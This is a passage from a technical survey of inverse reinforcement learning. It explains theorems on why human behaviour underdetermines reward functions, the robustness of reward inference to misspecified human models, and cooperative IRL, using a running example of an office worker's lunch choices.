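| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the worker does in each state, 0 for anything else | Keep the worker to exactly the same routine |
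| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the worker does in each state, 0 for anything else | Stop the worker from following the routine |

Each pair predicts the worker's lunches perfectly in any weather. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because one half contains all the information about the person and the other half is trivial.

A cautious machine might hope to find a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound that Everitt and others proved in 2017: for any policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function. The reason is easy to see if rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that every reward function R has a negative, −R. The policy's own totals under R and −R cancel, which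 leaves

regret under R + regret under −R = best possible total under R − worst possible total under R

For the R that makes the right side largest, the right side equals the largest possible regret, so at least one of the two terms on the left must be half of that or more. For a single lunch, the worst mistake is to pick an option worth −1 over one worth 1, a regret of 2. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in that case, and no other rule has a better worst case. This guarantee covers only the worst case. A machine with any sensible prior over reward functions could have much lower expected regret, but the prior would have to come from a source other than behaviour.

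### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has two steps:

- Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy.
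- Anyone who has the policy can produce the degenerate pairs with very little extra code. The greedy planner needs only a loop that finds the largest number, and its reward function needs only a check on whether an action matches the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore barely longer than the policy.

Together these make the degenerate pairs at most a small constant c longer than the shortest pair. A similar argument applies to the true pair. If we replace R with −R and the planner with one that first flips the sign of its input, the two changes cancel and the policy stays the same. A simplicity prior therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

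The constant depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every program length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, defined as those in which the operations above add at most c to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since they can all express a loop and a minus sign briefly, but which values of c count as small is a matter of judgement.

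Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising long running times does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function does not help either, because zero is the simplest of all. Requiring a simple planner also fails, because few planners are simpler than the greedy one.

### How much of this is proved

The results about compatibility and regret are theorems, and so are the results about short programs, given a reasonable language. But to conclude that a simplicity prior leads to the wrong answer, one must also show that the pair people would consider reasonable is noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give informal arguments for it. A reasonable pair has to contain detailed information about biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's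 social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from errors, without success.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but that is not enough to establish the conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, and its shortest description may well be an account of what the person wants and how the person plans. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they would have to contain it. The reasoning may also prove too much. One could replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that ever happens and a single law that events follow the list, yet few people conclude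 from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

The comparison with physics is imperfect, since physicists mainly want to predict what would happen in various circumstances, and all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour in every circumstance. The pairs differ on which actions were mistakes. The objection also does not affect the result about opposites, because even if the reasonable pair is the shortest of all, its negative is at most c longer. A prior that halves with every extra bit favours the reasonable pair by about 1,000 to 1 if the difference is ten bits, but by only 2 to 1 if it is one bit.

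### Mistakes and the limits of prediction

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, had already argued, without theorems, that unlimited data would not be enough. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task was to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem and considered it wide open.

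The difficulty comes from wanting the machine to do better than the person. If the goal is to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert's behaviour is always an improvement, but even a perfect one reproduces the expert's mistakes. Doing better requires separating those mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, so the model of errors is, in Christiano's words, "the main affair". Predicting behaviour more accurately does not provide a model of errors, as the example of Bob the smoker showed.

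Christiano concedes that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. The taxi routes that Ziebart and colleagues studied are an example. But he expects that for tasks like designing a city or running a company, a model of human imperfection would be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. This is an informed guess, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that some assumption is necessary but not how elaborate it has to be.

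### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for claims about the reward function or the planner that nobody could deduce from observation. People must rely on such assumptions all the time, since they judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and their judgements often agree. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality with a positive β, which immediately rules out the anti-greedy planner. Another is the claim that the office worker's habit is a bias rather than a taste for the familiar.

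Asking the worker what they want does not remove the need for assumptions. The complete policy includes the worker's reply to any question, so the indifferent planner reproduces "I should have had the noodles" along with everything else. That sentence is evidence of what the worker wants only if the observer assumes that people tend to be sincere and to know what they want.

Examining how a person makes decisions might help identify their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Alice's decision procedure would distinguish them, because it would show whether she estimates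 her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls if they are bad. But someone observing her brain would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that again requires assumptions.

The theorems are also limited to machines that learn the planner and the reward function together from a single stream of data, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In practice, researchers who learn planners add further information or assumptions, such as tasks on which the reward is known or a planner that starts out close to Boltzmann rationality.

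### Returning a set of reward functions

Another response is to stop asking for a single answer. Methods based on feasible reward sets return every reward function that fits the behaviour under some stated condition. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this approach to several people who share a reward function and all pursue it imperfectly. For each person k, someone declares an upper limit εₖ on how much reward that person's behaviour loses. A reward function r is feasible if, for every k,

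(best possible total under r) − (person k's total under r) ≤ εₖ

The assumptions here limit how much reward people can lose through mistakes, but don't specify how they make those mistakes. Each new person adds a condition, so the set of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour can only shrink or stay the same.

For the worker who chose the canteen on eight days out of ten, we can scale the two rewards so that they are at least 0 and add up to 1. If noodles are better by g, the worker loses 0.8g per lunch on average. If the canteen is better by g, the average loss is 0.2g. A declared limit of 0.1 on this loss means that noodles can be better by at most 0.125 and the canteen by at most 0.5. If the worker goes to the canteen from habit and noodles are really better by 0.5, the true loss is 0.4, so a limit of 0.1 excludes the true rewards. A limit of 0.4 includes them, but it also includes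 every reward function that favours the canteen.

The limit is therefore a normative assumption, since it bounds how far people fall short of a standard that nobody can observe. It is weaker than a full human model and has the advantage of being explicit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually.

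A constant reward function is degenerate but feasible under any limit, because nobody can lose reward when everything has the same reward. To choose a useful member of the feasible set, Kim and colleagues look for the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy, which they assume to be clearly worse.

They prove that a group of people can suffice to recover the right set even if none of them is close to optimal, provided that their behaviour covers enough ground and the relevant limits are nearly exact. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward function. Their method reduced this shortfall from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. The shortfall barely fell with a maximum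 entropy method, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score answers from their examples. Trained on examples from all five, it scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. In both tests, the demonstrators' errors came from gaps in their knowledge, which differed between demonstrators. If all demonstrators shared a bias, comparing them would not reveal it, and only the declared limits could keep the machine from inferring the wrong reward function.

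## Proofs about what happens when the human model is wrong

Researchers often use a human model that they know isn't quite right. Whether this is reasonable depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate proved that tiny errors can ruin the inference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

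### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. The person's actual planner is another such function, g. A person with the true reward function R* behaves according to g(R*). The observer has unlimited data and looks for a reward function R_H that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed model:

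f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if, for every R*, every R_H that solves this equation is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce any policy that g produces, and that the observer would infer a reward function equivalent to R* if f were correct.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for when reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stronger standard also requires them to rank all other policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable. They prove that two reward functions meet the stronger standard exactly when potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

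They also prove that the model f is robust to the person's actual behavior g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t maps every reward function to an equivalent one. This means the person must behave just as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function.

Under this condition, the noiseless model is not robust to any misspecification. If two reward functions have the same optimal policies, a noiseless chooser behaves the same way under both, so f(t(R)) equals f(R) and g would have to equal f. Even when the noiseless model is correct, it generally can't identify the ordering of all policies.

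The Boltzmann model does much better. An observer who uses it will find the optimal policies if the person takes every action with positive probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The probabilities don't have to follow the exponential formula. Suppose the office worker's lunches have Q-values of 2.6 for noodles, 2 for the canteen and 1 for the sandwich. The vending machine is close by, so the worker chooses noodles 40% of the time, the sandwich 35% and the canteen 25%. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that noodles beat the sandwich by 0.13 and the canteen by 0.47. The observer is right that noodles are best, but if the noodle bar closes, the observer will recommend the sandwich, which is the worst of the three.

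The observer gets the full ordering right only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser and the observer's model is wrong about nothing except β. The person's β may depend on the reward function, but it must be the same in every state. A worker who chooses more carelessly when tired therefore meets the condition for optimal policies but not the one for the full ordering.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on how suboptimal the person looks to the machine when β is wrong. The bound applies to the version of the model with soft values, where a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. It grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is four times as high for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

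An observer who assumes one version of the Boltzmann model can infer the wrong reward from a person who follows another. Suppose the canteen serves one dish worth 2.1 and the noodle bar serves two dishes worth 2 each, with no discounting and β = 1. For a worker who follows maximum causal entropy, crossing the park to the noodle bar has a soft value of 2 + log 2 ≈ 2.69, so the worker crosses 64% of the time. An observer who applies the Boltzmann formula to ordinary Q-values will wrongly conclude that the noodle bar has the better food.

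| Human model | The observer finds the right optimal policies if the person | The observer finds the right ordering of all policies if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Matches the model exactly | No guarantee, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann, ordinary Q-values | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Matches the model except for β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same optimal policies | Matches the model except for the weight on randomness |

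A bias with a direction can easily break the Boltzmann condition in the middle column, even though the condition looks mild. When noodles are better by 0.6, a habit bonus of 0.5 for the canteen still leaves noodles as the more common choice, at 52%. A bonus of 0.7 makes the canteen more common, and the observer wrongly infers that the worker prefers it. Even a bonus of 0.01 fails the definition, because robustness has to hold for every reward function, including those where noodles are better by less than 0.01. The definition is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't distinguish this trivial failure from a serious one.

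### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

To separate small errors from large ones, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a measure of distance between reward functions. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between individual rewards, is a poor fit because it doesn't track whether two reward functions order policies the same way. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 leaves that order unchanged but can put the new reward function very far from the original. Reward functions with opposite preferences can also be very close together, as when one worker prefers noodles by 0.01 and another prefers the canteen by 0.01.

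Skalse and Abate instead use STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, which compares reward functions in three steps:

1. Take all the reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and pick the smallest one (measured by its Euclidean length).
2. Divide it by its length, so that the scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the Euclidean distance between the two results.

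The distance lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if both reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions, each scaled to length 1, are at right angles and therefore √2/2 ≈ 0.71 apart. At a distance of 0.5, the angle is 60°, so the reward functions still partly agree.

For a single choice of lunch, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. In the vending machine example, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.66, even though the observer was right about the best lunch. The distance is large because it reflects the worst mistake someone could make by relying on the inferred rewards. Here, that person might switch from the canteen to the sandwich and lose 1 unit of reward, when the best and worst lunches differ by 1.6.

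This connection with regret is the main argument for STARC. Suppose a machine switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because the inferred reward function rates π₂ at least as highly. If J(π) is the true expected total reward of a policy, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest possible J − lowest possible J) × (STARC distance)

where U is a constant. There is also a lower bound of the same form, since some such switch always loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. An older measure called EPIC lacks them, and can put two reward functions almost as far apart as possible when they differ only by S′-redistribution.

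Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to describe exactly which planners the Boltzmann model is robust to. The distance stays below 0.1 only if the person behaves like a Boltzmann chooser whose rewards have been altered by at most about 20% of their standardised size, not counting changes that preserve the ordering. They concede that this condition is hard to interpret, so they also study particular kinds of error.

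### Small changes in behaviour

One might hope that a human model which predicts almost the right behaviour would lead to almost the right reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous human model meets this condition under STARC. (A model is continuous if small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model.)

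The two nearly indifferent workers show why. At β = 1, the one who prefers noodles by 0.01 chooses them 50.25% of the time and the other chooses them 49.75% of the time, so opposite preferences produce policies that differ by only half a percentage point. Even an observer with a perfect human model would need to see roughly 150,000 lunches to be reasonably sure which worker is which.

This case matters even though a worker who barely cares loses only 0.01 by eating the wrong lunch. An observer can infer only the product of β and the reward gap from behaviour. A very careless worker with a β of 0.01 and a gap of 1 would choose in the same way, but would lose much more.

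Skalse and Abate show that requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, because potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour. A limit on the size that remains after removing the shaping would work better. With both a lower and an upper limit of this kind, the Boltzmann model meets the condition for small enough changes in behaviour. The lower limit excludes people with very weak preferences, and the upper limit excludes people whose preferences are so strong that their choices no longer show how strong they are.

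### Small errors in the discount factor or the environment

The observer also has to assume how much the person discounts the future. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong optimal policies, but expected a nearly correct one to give similar results to the correct one. A year later, they proved that this is not guaranteed.

Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of γ₁ and the person's real one is γ₂. The observer cannot distinguish a reward function R from R + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the version with potential shaping based on γ₁. Adding and subtracting γ₂Φ(s′) gives

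R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is potential shaping based on γ₂, so it doesn't change how someone with the real discount factor ranks policies. The last term does affect the ranking, because it works like an extra reward for entering state s′. Since Φ can be any size, this term can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

The worker with γ = 0.9 values the canteen at 2, the walk in the rain at −1 and the noodles at 4. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it can match the worker's choices by setting the walk to −0.96, the noodles to 4 and leaving hungry to 0. With the real discount factor, crossing the park is then worth −0.96 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.64, close to the true 2.6. But shaping these rewards with a score of 100 for the noodle bar fits the choices equally well. It sets the walk to 88.04, the noodles to −96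 and leaving hungry to −100, which makes crossing the park worth 88.04 − 0.9 × 96 = 1.64 with the real discount factor. This is less than the canteen's 2, so a machine that used the shaped rewards with that discount factor would send the worker to the canteen.

Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ can lead to a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more. The result covers the noiseless model, the Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy, and they expect it to hold for almost any model with exponential discounting. This matters in practice because, as they note, published estimates of how fast people discount vary considerably.

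The lunch example also shows the limits of the result. A machine that also planned with γ = 0.89 would still recommend noodles, since its two mistakes would cancel out as long as nothing else changed. The harmful reward function is bizarre, because it describes someone who loves walking in the rain and hates being at the noodle bar, with or without food. Smaller errors in γ require more extreme rewards. An error of 0.01 changes the recommendation once Φ exceeds 64, but an error of 0.001 changes it only once Φ exceeds about 600.

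Errors about the environment have a similar effect through S′-redistribution. Suppose the noodle bar opens at random half the time, and the worker acts as if arriving were worth 2 on average. An observer who thinks it opens 51% of the time could conclude that arriving is worth 100 when it is open and −100 when it is closed. Those values average 2 under the observer's odds (0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100) but 0 under the real ones.

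The rewards don't need to be this extreme if the error about the environment is larger. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which someone who tries to go right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, each a third of the time. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. If the grid is not slippery, the first reward function favours going right and the second penalises it.

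In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate discuss removing these counterexamples by restricting the reward functions that the observer considers. For example, S′-redistribution is impossible if rewards cannot depend on the next state, and potential shaping is impossible if only a single transition has a reward. But a restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it.

### Wrong assumptions about what people could do and what they knew

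The observer may also be wrong about which options the person had. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who mistakenly thinks an action was available to a person may conclude that the person strongly prefers not to take it.

Suppose the canteen is closed for repairs for ten days and the worker eats noodles every day. The observer doesn't know about the repairs and initially considers it equally likely that noodles are better by 1 and that the canteen is better by 1. These lunches contain no information about which the worker prefers. But under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each noodle lunch multiplies the odds in favour of noodles by e, so the observer ends up favouring noodles by about 22,000 to 1. The guarantee for the Boltzmann model doesn't apply here because it requires the worker to take the best action most often, and the best action may be unavailable.

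The opposite mistake can be harmless. If the worker is a true Boltzmann chooser who sometimes brings lunch from home, and the observer leaves those days out, the odds between noodles and the canteen stay the same because they don't depend on a third option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied wrong assumptions about people's options in the reward-rational framework of Jeon and colleagues and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that the effects can be catastrophic.

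Steinhardt and Evans raise the same concern about what people know, as in the example of the walk to the closed café. Benac and colleagues address cases where the record may lack something the person knew. They search for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for the apparent mistake.

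### A bound on the damage

Hong and colleagues ask whether better human models lead to better inferred rewards. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer chooses the parameters that make the person's recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues measure error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average amount by which the log-probability the model gives to the person's choices falls below their true log-probability, and it is 0 for a perfect model.

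One theorem shows that when actions are continuous, as in steering, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred parameters. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. The only recorded choice is 1, so an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model infers that θ is near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and a quirk makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers very close to 1 than the Boltzmann model predicts. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, so the assumed model describes it almost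 perfectly.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, while almost identical actions stay improbable. A new set of recordings would reveal such a coincidence.

Their second theorem is positive. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model)

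The divergence is an average over the states that the person visits, and c is a positive constant. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The published proof has a gap, because it drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, which it is not. With unlimited data, however, the bound follows from a short argument:

- Let ℓ(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices. The inferred parameters θ̃ make ℓ as high as possible. Strong log-concavity means that ℓ curves downwards at a rate of at least c, so ℓ(θ̃) exceeds ℓ(θ*), its value at the true parameters, by at least c/2 times the squared error.
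- No model can predict the person's choices better on average than the person's real choice probabilities. The gap between ℓ(θ̃) and ℓ(θ*) therefore cannot exceed the gap between the real probabilities and the model at θ*, which is the KL divergence.

Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of each action curves downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes. For a Boltzmann choice between noodles and the canteen, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing noodles. This is 0.25 if the worker is undecided and about 0.05 if they choose noodles 95% of the time, so the bound is about five times looser in the second case.

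Hong and colleagues argue that the assumption is often natural. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. But they give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If an observer sees the person go up, θ could be in either of two separate ranges.

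They go on to bound the KL divergence for particular biases. If the person discounts with γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

This bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. For the office worker with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, two actions and a largest reward of 4, the bound is 14.5, while the actual divergence at the door is about 0.0002.

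### Tests with simulated biases and ten players

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on three small grids with walls and lava. The simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a closer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they pursued the distant goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. For each bias, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the KL divergence. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, because the same misjudgement about slipping changed behaviour more on some grids than on others.

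The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways or had not finished learning the game.

For a test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a version of the game with simpler controls. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the group and treated it as the true human policy. They then tested human models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position fell as the human policy's share increased.

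This is encouraging but weak evidence. Every model in the series lay on a direct path from near-optimal play to the human policy, and the last one was the human policy itself, so the error was bound to be small at the end. Researchers trying to improve a human model have no such path, and may correct one bias while getting another wrong. The observer also had to infer only a single number in all of these tests.

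### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of Hong and colleagues. They object to measuring error by ordinary distance, for the reasons given above. They point out that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice. They also describe strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

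The objection about distance matters even in a simple case. Suppose noodles are better by 0.6 and the worker has a habit bonus of 0.7 for the canteen. An observer who uses the plain Boltzmann model infers that noodles are worse by 0.1. The KL divergence is only 0.06 and the squared error is 0.49, just within the bound of 0.53, but the observer still recommends the wrong lunch. Hong and colleagues have a reason for bounding the distance, though. People infer rewards to use them in new environments, and some environments would turn even a small error into a large loss, so nobody can bound the loss without knowing the new environment.

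The theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of reward functions. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, so if θ can vary in a way that amounts to shaping, the log-probability of every action does not change in that direction. Strong log-concavity rules this out, and with it the counterexamples that Skalse and Abate use for the discount factor. On the grids with lava, for example, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the observer could not vary Φ. The leftover term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), is consistent with both results, since the harm shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor when Φ is bounded, but no error is safe when Φ can be any size.

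Skalse and Abate prove worst-case results, and they acknowledge that a single pair of reward functions is enough to break robustness, even if most pairs cause no trouble. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says their earlier work shows that a wrong model "almost always" produces incorrect reward functions. Hong and colleagues' tests are closer to typical cases, but they cover only problems where the researchers already know nearly everything about the reward.

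When less is known about the reward, the outcome depends on how the observer chooses among reward functions that fit equally well. In the example with the wrong discount factor, if the observer always sets the reward for leaving hungry to 0, it values crossing the park at 2.64 and recommends the right lunch. This convention keeps Φ at 0, so the error in the discount factor does little harm. However, the convention still gives the wrong rewards if the worker minds leaving hungry.

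## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a game

The theorems so far assume that the person's behaviour does not depend on how the machine uses it. But an office worker who knows that a robot will fetch lunch for the next month has a reason to choose carefully today, because the robot will learn from the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accounted for this incentive by treating reward inference as a game in which the person and the machine share a reward function.

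### The elements of the game

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples, and only the human knows how much each is worth. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes a much larger batch alone.

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world | The number of paperclips and staples so far, and the round |
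| A_H | The human's actions | Make 2 paperclips, 2 staples or 1 of each |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | The new items join the pile and the next round begins |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, the reward parameter that only the human sees | All numbers from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
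| P₀ | The probabilities of starting states and values of θ, known to both players | An empty pile, with every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1 |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. At each step, both players see the state, act and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the human's actions are the robot's only evidence about θ. An optimal policy pair is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

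CIRL differs from ordinary IRL in the robot's goal. An IRL system could adopt the inferred reward function as its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that watches someone every morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but its goal shouldn't become getting coffee for itself. In CIRL the robot's goal is always to collect reward for the human, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ.

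CIRL also changes the human's role. In IRL, a demonstrator acts as if nobody were learning from the demonstration, whereas in CIRL the human can show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot can ask what a button does. The game has no separate reward for teaching, so teaching is worthwhile only because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both players.

### Why the robot only needs to remember a belief

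Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker. This avoids a seemingly endless chain of reasoning, in which the robot has to work out what the human's action means, which depends on what the human expects the robot to conclude, which depends on how the robot interprets actions, and so on.

A hypothetical coordinator knows everything that both the human and the robot know, which does not include θ. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human, who knows the true θ, takes the action listed for it. The coordinator sees this action and rules out every θ for which the rule lists a different action.

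Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the human makes two staples, θ must be below 1/3, and all values in that range remain equally likely.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single agent cannot see part of the state. The hidden part is θ, so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. Any two histories that lead to the same visible state and the same belief about θ leave the coordinator with the same options and the same expected rewards. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, except that the human's actions also depend on θ, which the human knows.

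Once the human has stopped acting, the robot needs only the average reward function under its belief. It can't learn any more, so it should maximise that average. After seeing two staples in the example above, it should act as though θ were 1/6.

Reducing the game to a POMDP also makes it easier to solve. General methods for two players with different information take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, and the reduction removes one of the two exponentials. But the reduction assumes that the human and the robot both follow instructions from the same coordinator, and real people have not received those instructions.

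### Paperclips and staples

Suppose the robot uses IRL and assumes that the human is an expert who maximises the reward from the two items. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. Making one of each is optimal only when θ is exactly 0.5.

If the human makes two staples, the robot therefore infers that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Ninety staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. By symmetry, if the human makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 paperclips. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, since 90 of either kind would be worth only 45.

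A human who knows how the robot will reply can work out the total for each choice:

- Two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ).
- Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.
- One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51.

At θ = 0.49, the expert choice is two staples, for a total of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. Making one paperclip and one staple earns slightly less in the first round, 1 instead of 1.02, but the robot's batch is then worth 50 instead of 45.9, which brings the total to 51.

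One of each is at least as good as two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92. It is at least as good as two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). The robot then has no reason to change its replies, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that they form the optimal equilibrium.

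IRL assumes that the human gives expert demonstrations. If a robot makes this assumption and responds as well as it can, the human's best response is to stop giving expert demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly.

The theorem shows that this happens in some games, but not how much difference it makes. In this game the difference is small. The human departs from expert behaviour for about 11% of the values of θ, and the average total rises only from 69 to about 69.3. The robot's false assumption also does no harm, because the robot makes 50 of each whether it believes that θ is exactly 0.5 or somewhere near 0.5. A later section covers experiments on how much teaching matters in more complicated tasks.

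### A faster solution that allows for human error

The coordinator's problem has few states but a huge number of actions. A rule gives a human action for every value of θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules, and each can be paired with any of the robot's actions. If θ could take only ten values, the coordinator in the paperclips game would have 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options at each step.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that nearly all of these options are unnecessary. Their method works backwards from the end of the game, as standard POMDP methods do, and considers possible plans for the robot at each step. A plan σ consists of an immediate action a_R and a continuation plan v(a_H) for each action a_H the human might take. The method has already calculated α, the expected total reward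 of each continuation plan from each state s, where s includes θ.

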